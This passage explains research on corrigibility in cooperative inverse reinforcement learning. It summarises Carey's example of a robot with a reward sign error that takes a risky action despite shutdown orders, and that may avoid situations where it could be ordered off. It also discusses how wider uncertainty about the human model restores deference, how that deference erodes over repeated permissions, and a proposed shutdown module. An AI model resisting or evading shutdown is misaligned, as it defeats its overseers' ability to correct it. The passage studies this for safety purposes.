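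Carey's main example is a sign error. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. Only the person knows which value applies. In one game in ten, a programming error makes the robot value the risky action at 2 or 54. It then always takes the risky action, even if the person orders it to shut down, because both values are higher than 1. This loses 50 points in 5 per cent of games, enough to make the average result negative whatever the person does.

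If the robot must obey a shutdown order, the person can keep the average positive. But Carey shows that a faulty robot may then avoid situations where it can receive the order. A wrong prior belief about what the person wants can cause the same problems as a wrong reward.

One reply is to make the robot uncertain about its model of the human too. A commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for this because any such model will always have errors. Another commenter describes an AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it may decide that you're reluctant to admit your real taste, whereas a less certain AI could believe you.

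In the example with the 95 per cent cue, the robot will wait for permission if it assigns a probability of just 0.6 per cent to the person's cue being random. If the cue had been right 99 per cent of the time in training, that probability would need to be almost 9 per cent.

Waiting also lets the robot learn. Each time the person stops it, the odds that the cue is random increase about 3.6-fold. As with the tomato soup, the robot can't learn that the cue is random if it ruled that out from the start.

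The protection can wear off, though. Suppose the robot initially assigns a 5 per cent probability to the cue being random. If it considers only the current decision, it will stop waiting after five permissions in a row. A person whose cue is random will give five in a row about 3 per cent of the time, and the robot will then act on a meaningless cue without asking.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* identifies further problems that arise when the game is repeated. A robot told to switch off may do nothing for a round and then propose something else, because it could still be useful later. Letting the person say "wait" as well as "switch off" fixes this problem. People are also more likely to misjudge long plans, and asking for permission takes up their time, so even a well-designed robot may sometimes act without asking.

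When the robot's model of the human is wrong, wider uncertainty about human behaviour can therefore restore deference, provided the robot considers a model close to the truth. It doesn't fix the sign error Carey describes, because that error is in the reward. Carey argues that reasoning about every possible error is computationally infeasible, and proposes a small shutdown module that developers can verify separately. The module should work even if the rest of the system is badly wrong, and the system should have no incentive to remove or avoid it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.
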